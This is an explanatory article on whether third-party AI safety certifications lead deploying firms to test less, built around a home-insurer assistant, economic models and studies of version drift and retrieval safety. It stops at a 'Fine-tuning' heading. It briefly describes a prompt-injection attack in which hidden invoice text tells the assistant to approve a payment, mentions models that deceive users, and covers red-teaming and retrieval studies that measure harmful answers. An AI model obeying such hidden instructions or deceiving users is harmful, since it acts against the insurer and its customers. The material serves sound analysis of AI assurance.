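# Do third-party AI safety certifications crowd out deployers' own testing?

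## What is certified, and what crowding out would mean

In third-party AI certification, an outside body examines an AI model, a product built on one, or the company behind it, and vouches in writing that it met a named standard at a given time. Organisations that buy AI can read these certificates before they deploy a system, along with the test results and product descriptions that AI companies publish about their own models. People disagree about whether these organisations then do less testing of their own, and whether their systems become less safe as a result. Economists call it "crowding out" when one party provides less of something because another party provides it.

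### A provider, a deployer and an insurance assistant

A provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. A deployer uses a supplied model or system in its own product or work. For example, a mid-sized home insurer might want an assistant to answer its customers' messages. It cannot train a large language model, so it buys access to one and builds the rest. Its staff write the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), connect the model to policy documents and customer records, give it tools to open a claim and approve small payments, and decide when it must hand the conversation to a person.

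Many possible failures start in the insurer's part of the work. The assistant may promise payment for a pipe that has leaked for months, when the policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks. It may disclose one customer's file to another. A claimant may upload a repair invoice with hidden text telling the model to approve the payment, an attack called prompt injection. The provider has some influence over all of these, since a better model misreads fewer clauses and training can make a model more resistant to such attacks. But the provider never sees the policy wording, the customer records or the payment limit.

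### What each kind of evidence covers

Upstream assurance is any evidence of safety that exists before the deployer begins its own work. The easiest kind to obtain is the model card, a provider's published description of a model, its intended uses and its test results. Providers call the longer versions system cards. A model card need not involve a third party, and when one did take part, readers may learn little about what it did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of the leading AI developers, reports that system cards sometimes mention external evaluators only in general terms and often omit details of method.

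A published evaluation is narrower. It gives the results of a particular set of tests on a particular version of a model. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release testing by British and American government institutes found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Most outside assessment measures what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and increasingly what it tends to do, such as deceive its users. It provides little information about how the developer is run.

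An external audit of a lab (a company that trains leading models) can go further. An audit is a third party's examination of claims, systems or practices, and it may or may not end in a certificate. Auditors might check how well the lab protects its models from theft, who has the authority to stop a release, and whether staff followed the company's safety policy the last time it applied.

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023 as a standard for an "AI management system". This means an organisation's policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and procedures for correcting faults. A certification body checks that the organisation has these things and uses them. The standard sets no pass mark for a model's accuracy or its resistance to attack, so a certified provider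 can still supply a model that misreads insurance policies. The insurer could seek the same certificate for itself, but it would have the same limit.

AIUC-1, a standard from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), comes closer to covering what customers deal with. It applies to AI agents, which take actions through other software as well as produce text. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body. It combines AIUC-1 certification, which includes technical tests of the agent and quarterly retests, with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. If the insurer had bought a finished claims agent, an AIUC-1 certificate would cover something much like its own assistant, but ordinarily not the agent as the insurer had set it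 up, with the insurer's documents and payment limit.

The deployer's own testing begins before launch. The insurer's staff evaluate the assistant on questions whose right answers they know from the policy wording, and check that it opens only the records it should. They also red-team it, deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm by submitting doctored invoices, posing as someone else's spouse, or arguing with it until it gives way. After launch, staff monitor the assistant by reading a sample of conversations, tracing wrong payments to their cause, and rerunning the earlier tests whenever the provider changes the model or the insurer changes its instructions.

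### Crowding out and the missing comparison

Let t₁ be the amount of testing the insurer does when the model it buys comes with some upstream assurance, and t₀ the amount it would have done on the same assistant without that assurance. Let s₁ and s₀ be the safety of the deployed assistant in the same two situations. Crowding out means that t₁ is smaller than t₀. It is harmful when s₁ is also smaller than s₀.

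The second condition matters a good deal. Suppose the insurer would have spent forty days on testing but spends only thirty once it has a system card. If it would have used the other ten days to test whether the model explains how to make explosives, the assistant is no less safe, because the provider had already tested this more thoroughly than an insurer could. The insurer has sensibly reused someone else's work. If it would have used those days to test how the assistant handles questions about leaking pipes, it has relied on evidence that has no bearing on them. Even then, the assistant may be no less safe overall, because the prospect of an outside evaluation may have pushed the provider to fix faults that the insurer would never have found.

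Upstream assurance can also cause crowding in, where a deployer tests more or tests better because of it. If a system card reports that a model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the insurer has a reason to try doctored invoices, which it might not otherwise have thought of.

Crowding out is hard to measure because only one of the two situations ever occurs. A survey might find that most buyers of certified AI hardly test it, but that measures only t₁, and t₀ could be just as low. The insurer may have nobody who knows how to red-team a language model, or no budget for it, or may never have tested any software it bought. Comparing buyers of certified products with buyers of uncertified ones does not help much either. Cautious firms may insist on certificates and also test a great deal, which would hide crowding out. Firms without technical staff may look for certificates because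 they cannot test, which would look like crowding out where there is none.

Certification may also change who deploys AI. Suppose ten technically strong insurers each spend forty days testing a model, and a credible audit scheme then persuades thirty weaker firms to adopt the same model and test it for five days each. Average testing falls from forty days to under fourteen, although no firm has cut back. Whether that is a bad outcome depends on what the thirty firms would have done otherwise. They might have kept human agents on the phones or bought something worse. This is a separate question from whether certificates lead a given firm to test less.

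Better evidence would come from comparing the same deployers' testing before and after a certificate became available, or from comparing deployers when a rule brought certificates to some and not others. Without such comparisons, a record of staff dropping a planned test because the supplier held a certificate would at least link the reduction in testing to the certificate.

### Two opposed expectations

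Brundage and colleagues count less duplicated evaluation among the benefits of credible audits. Companies and public bodies can all draw on the same outside assessment of a frontier system (a general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best) instead of each trying to evaluate it themselves. They argue that this makes due diligence cheaper, especially for organisations with little AI safety expertise, and that adoption can then spread beyond a few sophisticated firms. The argument is reasonable, though incomplete. If a thousand insurers each tried to establish whether a model could help design a pathogen, they would waste a lot of money and most would do it badly.

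The same authors describe frontier auditing as "upstream" by design. It excludes companies that only deploy or integrate other firms' systems, and they expect high-risk settings to need assessments of the deployment as well as an audit of the developer. They add that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. On this view, the two kinds of assessment complement each other, and a good upstream audit makes the insurer's own testing more informative.

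Desai warns that if major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers might mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and so stands to gain from stricter rules on who may provide it, but the warning also counts against what the firm sells. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* goes further, warning that a badly designed system of assessment could miss the most consequential risks, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to meaningfully change employers' behaviour. The example is relevant because employers are deployers, but an audit that fails to change their behaviour is a different problem from one that leads them to stop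 doing their own checks.

Critics can point to financial auditing, where Brundage and colleagues themselves describe a persistent "expectations gap" between the public, who believe an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, and auditors, who see their job as more modest. If investors still misread financial audits after so long, an insurer's procurement team may well misread a new kind of AI audit.

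The disagreement is therefore more about whether deployers can tell which of their own tests upstream work replaces than about whether they should reuse that work. Neither view is a measurement of what deployers do.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' proposals include four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which label audits by how much confidence they justify. Auditors at the lower levels rely on what the company tells them and can detect honest errors, while those at the higher levels verify more themselves and aim to detect deliberate deception.

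| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | What they might conclude | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One system through its programming interface, in several versions and with safety filters on or off; some internal information | In three weeks of tests, no evidence that the system reliably assists novel cyberattacks | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
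| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; test logs, safety documents and decision records; staff across several departments | The company's own capability tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in systems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, training data, internal communications on safety; continuous monitoring | No undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
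| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware and facilities, with unannounced inspections by separate teams | The company is complying with agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts at evasion | Wholly new evasion techniques | Several million dollars a year |

The authors give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the leading edge. In January 2026, they thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with significant investment in both cases. They also concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards.

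A deployer can rely on conclusions from the lowest level only for a short time, because a developer can change a system's instructions, filters or tools without touching the model, and any such change may invalidate a finding. The authors call this configuration drift. From AAL-2 upward, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company deploys. At AAL-3, certifications lapse automatically after material changes.

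The insurer could still easily misread the scale. A higher level means greater confidence in conclusions about the developer, but it doesn't mean the auditors did any more testing of the insurer's assistant. An AAL-4 audit of the provider would involve inspecting chips and interviewing staff at short notice, but it wouldn't test how the assistant answers a question about a leaking pipe.

### Where auditing stands in December 2026

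According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as any paying user at the end of 2025. Their assessments were one-off, and companies often updated their systems without letting evaluators examine them again. Participation was voluntary and concentrated among a few developers. Brundage and colleagues regarded the non-profit evaluator METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report as one of the first audits to reach AAL-1.

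The largest change since then is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general.) As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out, the two-page document commits companies that train and deploy frontier models to four layers of control:

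- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing from outside
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes what they reveal

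The accord is voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that it leaves open the possibility of later regulation, and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the parties announced no means of enforcing it. The accord initially set no dates. In early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the six companies (with SpaceX now standing in for xAI, which it owns) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. Minimum internal standards for the technical controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the auditors may be in place before the standards they would most naturally audit against.

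The accord also does not settle how deep an audit has to go. Desai points out that it does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour. A three-week audit at AAL-1 and a year-long audit at AAL-2 would presumably both count. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presents as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give embedded evaluators the same access as an employee.

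Common standards may come from the industry itself. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes the three companies' plan for a safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by early 2027. Some state laws and bills instead provide for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government licenses or approves to check AI systems against set requirements.

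The audits under the accord will examine whether a lab's controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. They will not cover the insurer's assistant. But the insurer is a customer, and according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories expect the four layers to reassure customers, the companies themselves and the public that the technology works as it should.

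## Why a deployer might test less: the economic models

A customer that trusts an audit has less reason to pay for its own checks. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how large this effect would be if everyone maximised profit. In the paper's scenario, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing deployers. The language model lowers their production costs but sometimes causes accidents. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give unqualified legal advice to someone asking about a cancelled booking, and the agency would face fines or damage to its reputation. Both the provider and the deployers can spend money to make such accidents rarer.

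### Topping up to a target

The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety (n), then bargains with each deployer over the access fee. Each deployer, knowing n, chooses its own safety investment (k). Finally, the deployers compete by choosing how much to produce.

The effective level of safety in a deployer's product is k + n^ρ. The exponent ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well the provider's work carries over to the deployer's task. A unit of the deployer's own work counts in full, because an insurer can draw on its own customers' questions, while the provider has to work with general material. (A provider that makes no special effort has n = 1, which stands for the language model's basic safety.)

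Tsoy measures both n and k in items of safety-training data. Such data can come from red-teaming, but also from paying people to write examples of good answers, so k is safety investment in general, and testing is only part of it. An insurer could cut k by writing fewer training examples without testing any less. Testing makes an assistant safer only if somebody fixes the faults it reveals, and k includes that work too.

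The deployer weighs two costs. Its accidents reduce its profit by Ab/(k + n^ρ)^β. Here b is the accident cost per unit of output that more safety work could remove, β is how quickly that cost falls as the work accumulates, and A is how much the deployer's profit suffers when its unit costs rise. Its own safety work costs λk, where λ is the price of one unit. The deployer keeps adding units as long as the next one saves more than λ. That saving depends only on the total already in place, whoever supplied it, so the deployer always stops at the same total:

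k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Tsoy's Proposition 5.1 follows directly. The deployer supplies whatever the provider has left undone, and never less than zero:

k* = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose the target k_m is 100. The provider's contribution is the square root of its effort when ρ = 0.5 and the fourth root when ρ = 0.25.

| Provider's effort | Contribution if ρ = 0.5 | Deployer supplies | Total | Contribution if ρ = 0.25 | Deployer supplies | Total |
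| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 | 20 | 80 | 100 | about 4 | about 96 | 100 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 50 | 100 | about 7 | about 93 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 0 | 200 | about 14 | about 86 | 100 |

With ρ = 0.5, when the provider raises its effort from 400 to 2,500, the deployer cuts its own from 80 to 50. This crowding out is harmless because the product's total safety stays at 100. Once the provider's effort passes 10,000, the deployer has nothing left to cut, so further effort by the provider makes the product safer. With ρ = 0.25, the deployer would not stop work until the provider's effort reached 100 million.

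A deployer may also test little because its target is low. If β = 1 and an insurer's testers cost four times as much as another firm's, the insurer's target is 50 and the other firm's is 100. If a provider contributes 50, the insurer would do no testing. It would have done only 50 without the provider, so the provider's work accounts for half of the insurer's shortfall from 100.

### What the provider gains

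In the basic version of the model, the provider bears none of the cost of accidents. It invests in safety because deployers will pay a higher fee for a safer language model. But as long as deployers are adding safety work of their own, extra effort by the provider doesn't make any finished product safer. It lets deployers spend less on their own safety work, such as testing, and the provider collects part of the saving through the fee.

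The provider invests more effort when it has more customers, because the same work saves money for all of them. With m deployers, its effort is (m/4)² if the two sides have equal bargaining power, a unit of effort costs both the same, the fee is a flat subscription and ρ is 0.5. It would then invest 400 units of effort with 80 deployers and 2,500 with 200.

The provider invests less than would be best for the industry as a whole. With eighty deployers, the industry's joint profit would be highest if the provider invested 1,600, for a contribution of 40. The provider would spend 1,200 more than before, while each deployer would save 20, or 1,600 in total. Every product would be just as safe, and the industry would avoid 400 units of duplicated work, which is the benefit Brundage and colleagues expect from shared audits. The provider invests less than this because it keeps only half of what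 it saves its customers.

Tsoy shows that an upstream audit that forces the provider to meet a minimum level of effort never lowers total safety. But by the same arithmetic, a rule that raised the provider's effort from 400 to 2,500 would leave total safety unchanged, because each deployer would cut its own contribution by 30. At ρ = 0.5, the minimum would have to exceed 10,000 before customers got a safer product. A very strict minimum might drive the provider out of the market.

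### When the certificate is wrong

In Tsoy's model, deployers know exactly how much the provider has contributed, but real deployers have to estimate it from documents such as system cards and certificates. The calculations in the rest of this subsection add a certificate to the model and are not from Tsoy's paper.

Suppose the provider's true contribution is 20 but is certified as 50. The insurer, which wants a total of 100, supplies another 50, so the true total is 70. Had the insurer known the true contribution, it would have supplied 80. The shortfall of 30 equals the overstatement in the certificate. If the contribution had been certified as 100, the insurer would have supplied nothing and the total would have been 20.

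This leaves the insurer worse off. If β = 1, λ = 1 and Ab = 10,000, the target is 100. Accident losses equal 10,000 divided by the total, so they rise from 100 to about 143 when the total falls from 100 to 70. The insurer saves 30 on safety work but loses about 43 more to accidents.

The condition for harm also has to count any improvement that certification prompts in the provider. Let g₀ and g₁ be the provider's true contribution without and with the certificate, and k₀ and k₁ the deployer's own effort in the same two situations. Crowding out is harmful when

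k₀ − k₁ > g₁ − g₀

Crowding out is harmful when the deployer cuts its own work by more than the provider's real contribution rises. If the prospect of an audit leads the provider to improve from 20 to 40, but the certificate still reports 50, the deployer cuts its work by 30 while the provider adds only 20. The total falls from 100 to 90. If the provider really does reach 50, the total stays at 100 and the crowding out is harmless.

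An accurate certificate can cause the same problem. Suppose it reports that the provider invested 2,500, and the insurer assumes that ρ is 0.5 when it is really 0.25. The insurer credits the provider with 50 when the true contribution is about 7. It adds 50 of its own and ends up with about 57 instead of the 100 it expected. The insurer has overestimated how far general safety work applies to home insurance, which is easy to do because test results often transfer poorly from a model to a product built on it.

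One of Tsoy's appendices allows for several kinds of safety, each with its own ρ, and suggests how a careful insurer would avoid the mistake. Suppose the provider invests 10,000 in preventing help with explosives, where ρ is 0.5, and another 10,000 in reading contracts accurately, where ρ for this insurer's policies is only 0.05. The contributions are 100 and about 1.6. If the target is 100 for each, the insurer should do nothing more about explosives and supply about 98 toward reading its policies accurately.

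Awkwardly, this condition can classify crowding out as harmful even when the insurer has made no mistake. Suppose that, without a certificate, the insurer would have assumed that the provider contributed nothing and supplied all 100 itself. Since the provider was in fact contributing 20, the total would have been 120. With an accurate certificate, the insurer supplies only 80, and the total falls to 100. The assistant is less safe than it would have been, so the crowding out is harmful by definition. But the insurer comes out ahead, because on the figures above it saves 20 while its accident losses rise by about 17. Whether anyone should object depends on whether the insurer bears all of those losses.

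### Weak rules that backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) reach a more worrying result in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. Their simplest model has one provider and one deployer. They agree how to share the revenue, the provider brings the technology to some level of safety, and the deployer then raises that level. Revenue grows in proportion to final safety, and each side's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds.

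With no regulation, this deployer adds the same amount of safety whatever the provider has done, so there is no crowding out. Each extra unit of safety earns it the same amount however safe the technology already is, and the cost of that unit depends only on how much the deployer itself has added. If the revenue and cost parameters all equal 1 and the two sides share revenue equally, each adds 0.25 and final safety is 0.50.

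Now suppose a regulator requires the product's safety to be at least 0.49, a level it already exceeds. The provider now knows that the deployer will have to reach 0.49 even if the provider does nothing. If revenue is still shared equally, the provider does best by stopping work. Its payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.245, because it keeps half of almost the same revenue and no longer has any costs. The deployer has to supply the whole 0.49 and barely breaks even. In the paper's worked example, the two sides also renegotiate their shares. The provider then gets about 88 per cent of the revenue and still does roughly half the work, but final safety is again 0.49.

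A fall in safety from 0.50 to 0.49 is trivial, but a lower minimum can reduce safety more. When the two sides split revenue equally, the provider prefers to stop work under any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by about a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that a harmful minimum exists however the two sides divide the revenue, as long as both get a share.

In the equal-shares case, the deployer works harder than before, but the product is less safe because the rule on the deployer crowds out the provider's work. A survey of deployers' testing would show the increase in their effort but not the fall in safety.

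Tsoy does not find this effect, and attributes the difference to the earlier paper's stylised quadratic costs and its lack of an explicit model of competition and bargaining. How each model's deployer behaves before regulation also helps explain the difference. Tsoy's deployer already makes up for low effort by the provider, up to k_m, so a rule demanding k_m or less gives the provider no reason to change its plans. A stricter rule raises safety without reducing the provider's effort. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the deployer makes up for low effort only when the regulator forces it to, and the provider then reduces its own effort.

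Which deployer is more realistic depends on what the provider and the insurer are testing for. Both can check whether the assistant is rude to customers, and if the provider has done that well, the insurer can sensibly do less of it, as Tsoy's deployer does. But the insurer needs to test how the assistant handles leaking pipes no matter how polite the underlying AI model is, which is closer to the fixed addition in the other economic model. Real deployments need both kinds of test, so the insurer's total effort should fall by less than Tsoy's formula predicts.

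Laufer and colleagues also find that well-chosen rules can benefit both sides. In the same example, a safety minimum of 0.5 for the provider and 1 for the deployer doubles final safety from 0.50 to 1, and each side's payoff rises from about 0.19 to 0.25. Both sides would have preferred this outcome without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part. An accurate certificate could help enforce such an arrangement by showing the deployer that the provider had met its minimum.

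### Public information and private checking

Apart from any effect on the provider, a certificate gives deployers information. Economists studied how free public information affects private inquiry well before anyone certified AI, mostly with central banks and competing firms in mind. The standard reference is *Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014). According to *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022), that paper shows that people gather less precise private information when public information becomes more precise. The reason is diminishing returns, since a private study of a question is worth less if a free report has already settled most of it.

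In the simplest case, each unit of private precision (the inverse of the variance of the errors) costs the same, and nobody cares what anyone else does. People then have a target for total precision and buy only what free public information doesn't supply. With a target of 100, they buy 80 when public information supplies 20, and 50 when it supplies 50, as Tsoy's deployers do.

The effect grows when people want to act as others act, because public information also helps each person predict what everyone else will do. In Ui's formula, the private precision people acquire equals the gap between the target and the public supply, divided by 1 − α, where α measures how much they want to match one another. If α is 0.5, raising public precision from 20 to 50 reduces private precision from 160 to 100. Total precision falls from 180 to 150, even though the public information is accurate. A second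 paper by Ui, *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022), finds the same pattern with a different measure of information and its cost. More public information leaves people with less information overall exactly when they want to match each other.

Deployers may well want to match each other, because a manager who relied on the same certificate as every competitor can defend that decision even if the product fails. To the extent that this matters, a certificate could displace more testing than its contents justify. This is a conjecture, since Ui's papers are about other kinds of decision. If it is right, a widely used certificate would probably crowd out more testing than an obscure one with the same contents.

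Crowding out is weaker when each additional unit of private information costs more than the last. This is probably true of testing, since a firm can run the easy checks first. People also save money when they gather less private information, so Ui regards the overall effect on welfare as unclear.

The timing of free information also matters. In *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment with 156 participants, mostly undergraduates, in Guatemala and the United States. In each round, participants guessed whether a jar was red or blue. The jar held 60 balls of its own colour and 40 of the other. Everyone got four free draws and could buy up to five more. Some saw all four free draws before deciding how many to buy, while others saw only two or none.

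When the draws so far were evenly split, participants who expected more free draws later bought fewer, as the simple theory predicts. When the draws already favoured one colour, expecting more free draws led them to buy more. Someone who has seen three red balls and one blue, with no free draws to come, would need at least three more balls to change their guess, so buying one or two is pointless. Someone who has seen two reds, with two free draws to come, has equally strong evidence so far, but buying a single ball might change their guess when combined with the free draws.

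An insurer that already holds a favourable certificate is like the participant who has seen three reds and a blue. A day of its own testing is unlikely to change its decision to launch, so it may test extensively or not at all. If it expects further independent results, such as the quarterly retests under AIUC-1, a modest amount of testing is more worthwhile. The comparison is limited because an insurer can repair its assistant, whereas the colour of a jar is fixed. Even a small test that would never have stopped the launch may therefore be worth running for the faults it finds.

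### How far the assumptions hold

The target k_m is the level of safety that is best for the deployer's profits. If the insurer's customers lose as much from its mistakes as the insurer does, counting their losses too would double b and, with β = 1, raise the target from 100 to about 141. Tsoy adds that counting harm to consumers does not always call for more safety investment. Safer systems are cheaper to run, so firms sell more, and if much of the harm is a kind that safety work cannot prevent, the extra sales could do more damage than the extra safety avoids. A certificate could also lower the target if it came with legal protection for the deployer. If that protection halved b, k_m would fall to about 71, even if everything in the certificate were true.

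Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the existing liability from deployers to the provider, and the two sides can bargain over both the fee and the deployer's safety work, the provider charges more but nobody's investment changes.

The assumption that deployers are alike matters less, and relaxing it strengthens the case for upstream work. Suppose one deployer has a safety target of 100, another has a target of 30, and the provider contributes 50. The careful firm saves money by cutting its own work to 50, and stays at 100. The careless firm does nothing and still ends up at 50, above the 30 it would have reached alone. However, Tsoy's version with unequal firms still assigns them all the same ρ, whereas an unusual product would benefit less from the provider's work than an ordinary one.

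Tsoy's model doesn't cover catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become steadily rarer as safety data accumulate, which suits frequent, fairly small errors such as bad advice. A deployer might see no sign of a catastrophic failure before it happened, most of the damage would fall on other people, and a company can't lose more than it owns. So a deployer such as an insurer would have little reason to test for such failures even without a certificate, and a certificate would displace little testing. For these risks, it matters more whether the provider and its auditors do their work properly.

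The assumption of perfect audits is the hardest to defend. Tsoy supposes that a regulator can design a proper audit and impose fines large enough to enforce it. But at the lowest audit level described by Brundage and colleagues, auditors rely on what the company tells them. The provider also has a motive to overstate its contribution, since its fee depends on how much safety work its customers think it has saved them. At ρ = 0.5, a provider that contributes 20 but obtains a certificate for 50 avoids 2,100 units of effort.

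Even if the provider's audit were perfect, the insurer would still have to estimate ρ, which measures how well the provider's safety work carries over to the insurer's assistant. It has to do so from what the provider and its auditors publish and from what it knows about its own assistant. Neither Tsoy nor Laufer and colleagues estimate ρ for any real provider and deployer.

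## What a provider's evaluation tells a deployer about its own system

A system card describes a model as the provider tested it, sometimes months before a customer uses it. The insurer's customers use whichever version the provider or a hosting company is running that day, with that company's filters and the insurer's instructions, documents and tools added. Researchers have tested most of these additions one at a time. How much of the provider's safety work carries over to the finished product (ρ in Tsoy's model) depends on the addition and on the risk.

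### The model tested and the model served

Before relying on a published evaluation, a deployer needs to know that it is using the model the provider evaluated. Many model names are aliases that providers redirect to newer versions from time to time. Abraham and Bucknall's *Silent Updates* (2026) reports that DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

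For a study at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, researchers read the public documentation of 13 providers. Seven develop models and six are hosts, which run other firms' models on their own servers and sell access. To connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use, an outsider would need three things:

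- a version label for the exact model that the provider evaluated
- an identifier, visible through the programming interface (API), for the version now answering requests
- a clear account of which changes in behaviour lead the provider to evaluate again, or to narrow its earlier safety claims

No provider published all three. The researchers also ran four small tests on live systems. They compared DeepSeek V3 across different endpoints (the addresses customers send requests to), compared languages within one deployment, repeated prompts over 30 days with the randomness turned off, and looked at cases where a system steers the user somewhere safer without refusing. Behaviour varied with the endpoint, the language, the date and the type of response. Nobody outside the companies could tell whether a new model, a filter or something else had caused the differences.

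Abraham and Bucknall scored nine developers on 29 questions and found plenty of safety documentation but very little that tied it to a product. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identifies the evaluated version by a name that customers can also request, and some of its figures come from other internal versions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses the names "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not show which dated version produced the results. These findings are only about disclosure, so a provider that publishes none of this information may still be serving exactly the model it tested, but an insurer has no way to check.

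The insurer can partly protect itself by requesting a dated version, which the provider describes as fixed. But the software and hardware behind a dated version still change. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 "system fingerprints", codes that OpenAI returned to identify the configuration behind each answer. The four dated versions each produced between 37 and 163 different fingerprints. A new fingerprint may mean only a different server, not different behaviour, so the insurer cannot use the code to confirm that nothing important has changed.

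It can find out by rerunning a fixed set of its own test messages after every change. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, offers a simple measure of drift between one version of a system and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request and gₜ(x) is what version t does with it, such as answering, declining, passing it to a person or authorising an action. If the insurer reruns 400 old messages and the outcome changes for 12 of them, D is 3 per cent and staff read those 12. D does not detect a right answer that becomes a wrong one, because both count as answering, so staff also have to check whether the answers are correct. Testing before the update cannot replace these checks, because *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, also from ICML 2026, proves that tests of a model's visible responses cannot reliably establish whether it will stay safe after an update.

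A host adds its own settings. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also save money by storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision, which can affect its answers. Abraham and Bucknall found that only one of seven hosts, Together AI, discloses the precision for each model. Even the provider's own chat window may behave differently from its API. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) had models score a pseudo-scientific claim, and Gemini 3 Pro gave it an average of 15 through the API and 36 through the website. An insurance manager who tries a model on the website has therefore tested a different configuration from the one the company will buy. Running the same test messages through the host's endpoint before launch would expose most such differences.

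### Adding documents

The insurer's assistant looks up passages from policy documents and answers from them, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) were the first to show that RAG can make a model less safe even when no attacker has tampered with the documents. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia, and used an automated classifier to judge the answers.

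Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given the retrieved paragraphs, mostly less safely. Unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B rose from 0.3 to 9.2 per cent. Harmful paragraphs were rarely the cause, since about 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained none. With only harmless paragraphs, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's rate rose from 3.6 to 11.4 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only slightly, from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent. Some models put harmless information to harmful use, and others added knowledge from their training despite instructions to use only the documents.

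A follow-up, *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026), partly contradicts this. It tested five open models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 346 harmful questions and controlled what the documents contained. Harmful answers were most common when a document held the answer. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 16 per cent of the harmful questions correctly without documents and 83 per cent with such a document. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three of the five models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often, but Qwen still gave them more often. Every model was safer with random harmless documents than with none.

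This is fairly reassuring for the insurer on questions about weapons, because home-insurance policies are more like the random documents than the dangerous ones. But its fraud manual, which teaches staff to recognise staged claims, also contains the answer to a question that the assistant should refuse, and no provider could have tested the model with that manual. Choosing the model with the best published safety score would not solve this, because rankings can change when documents are added. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when a document contained the answer. The insurer would have to test the assistant with questions about its own sensitive material and with the retrieval system switched on.

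A provider's red-teaming can also overstate the weaknesses of a deployer's system. An and colleagues found that adversarial prompts that worked on a bare model often failed once the model was given documents, so a published weakness may not exist in the finished product.

### Fine-tuning

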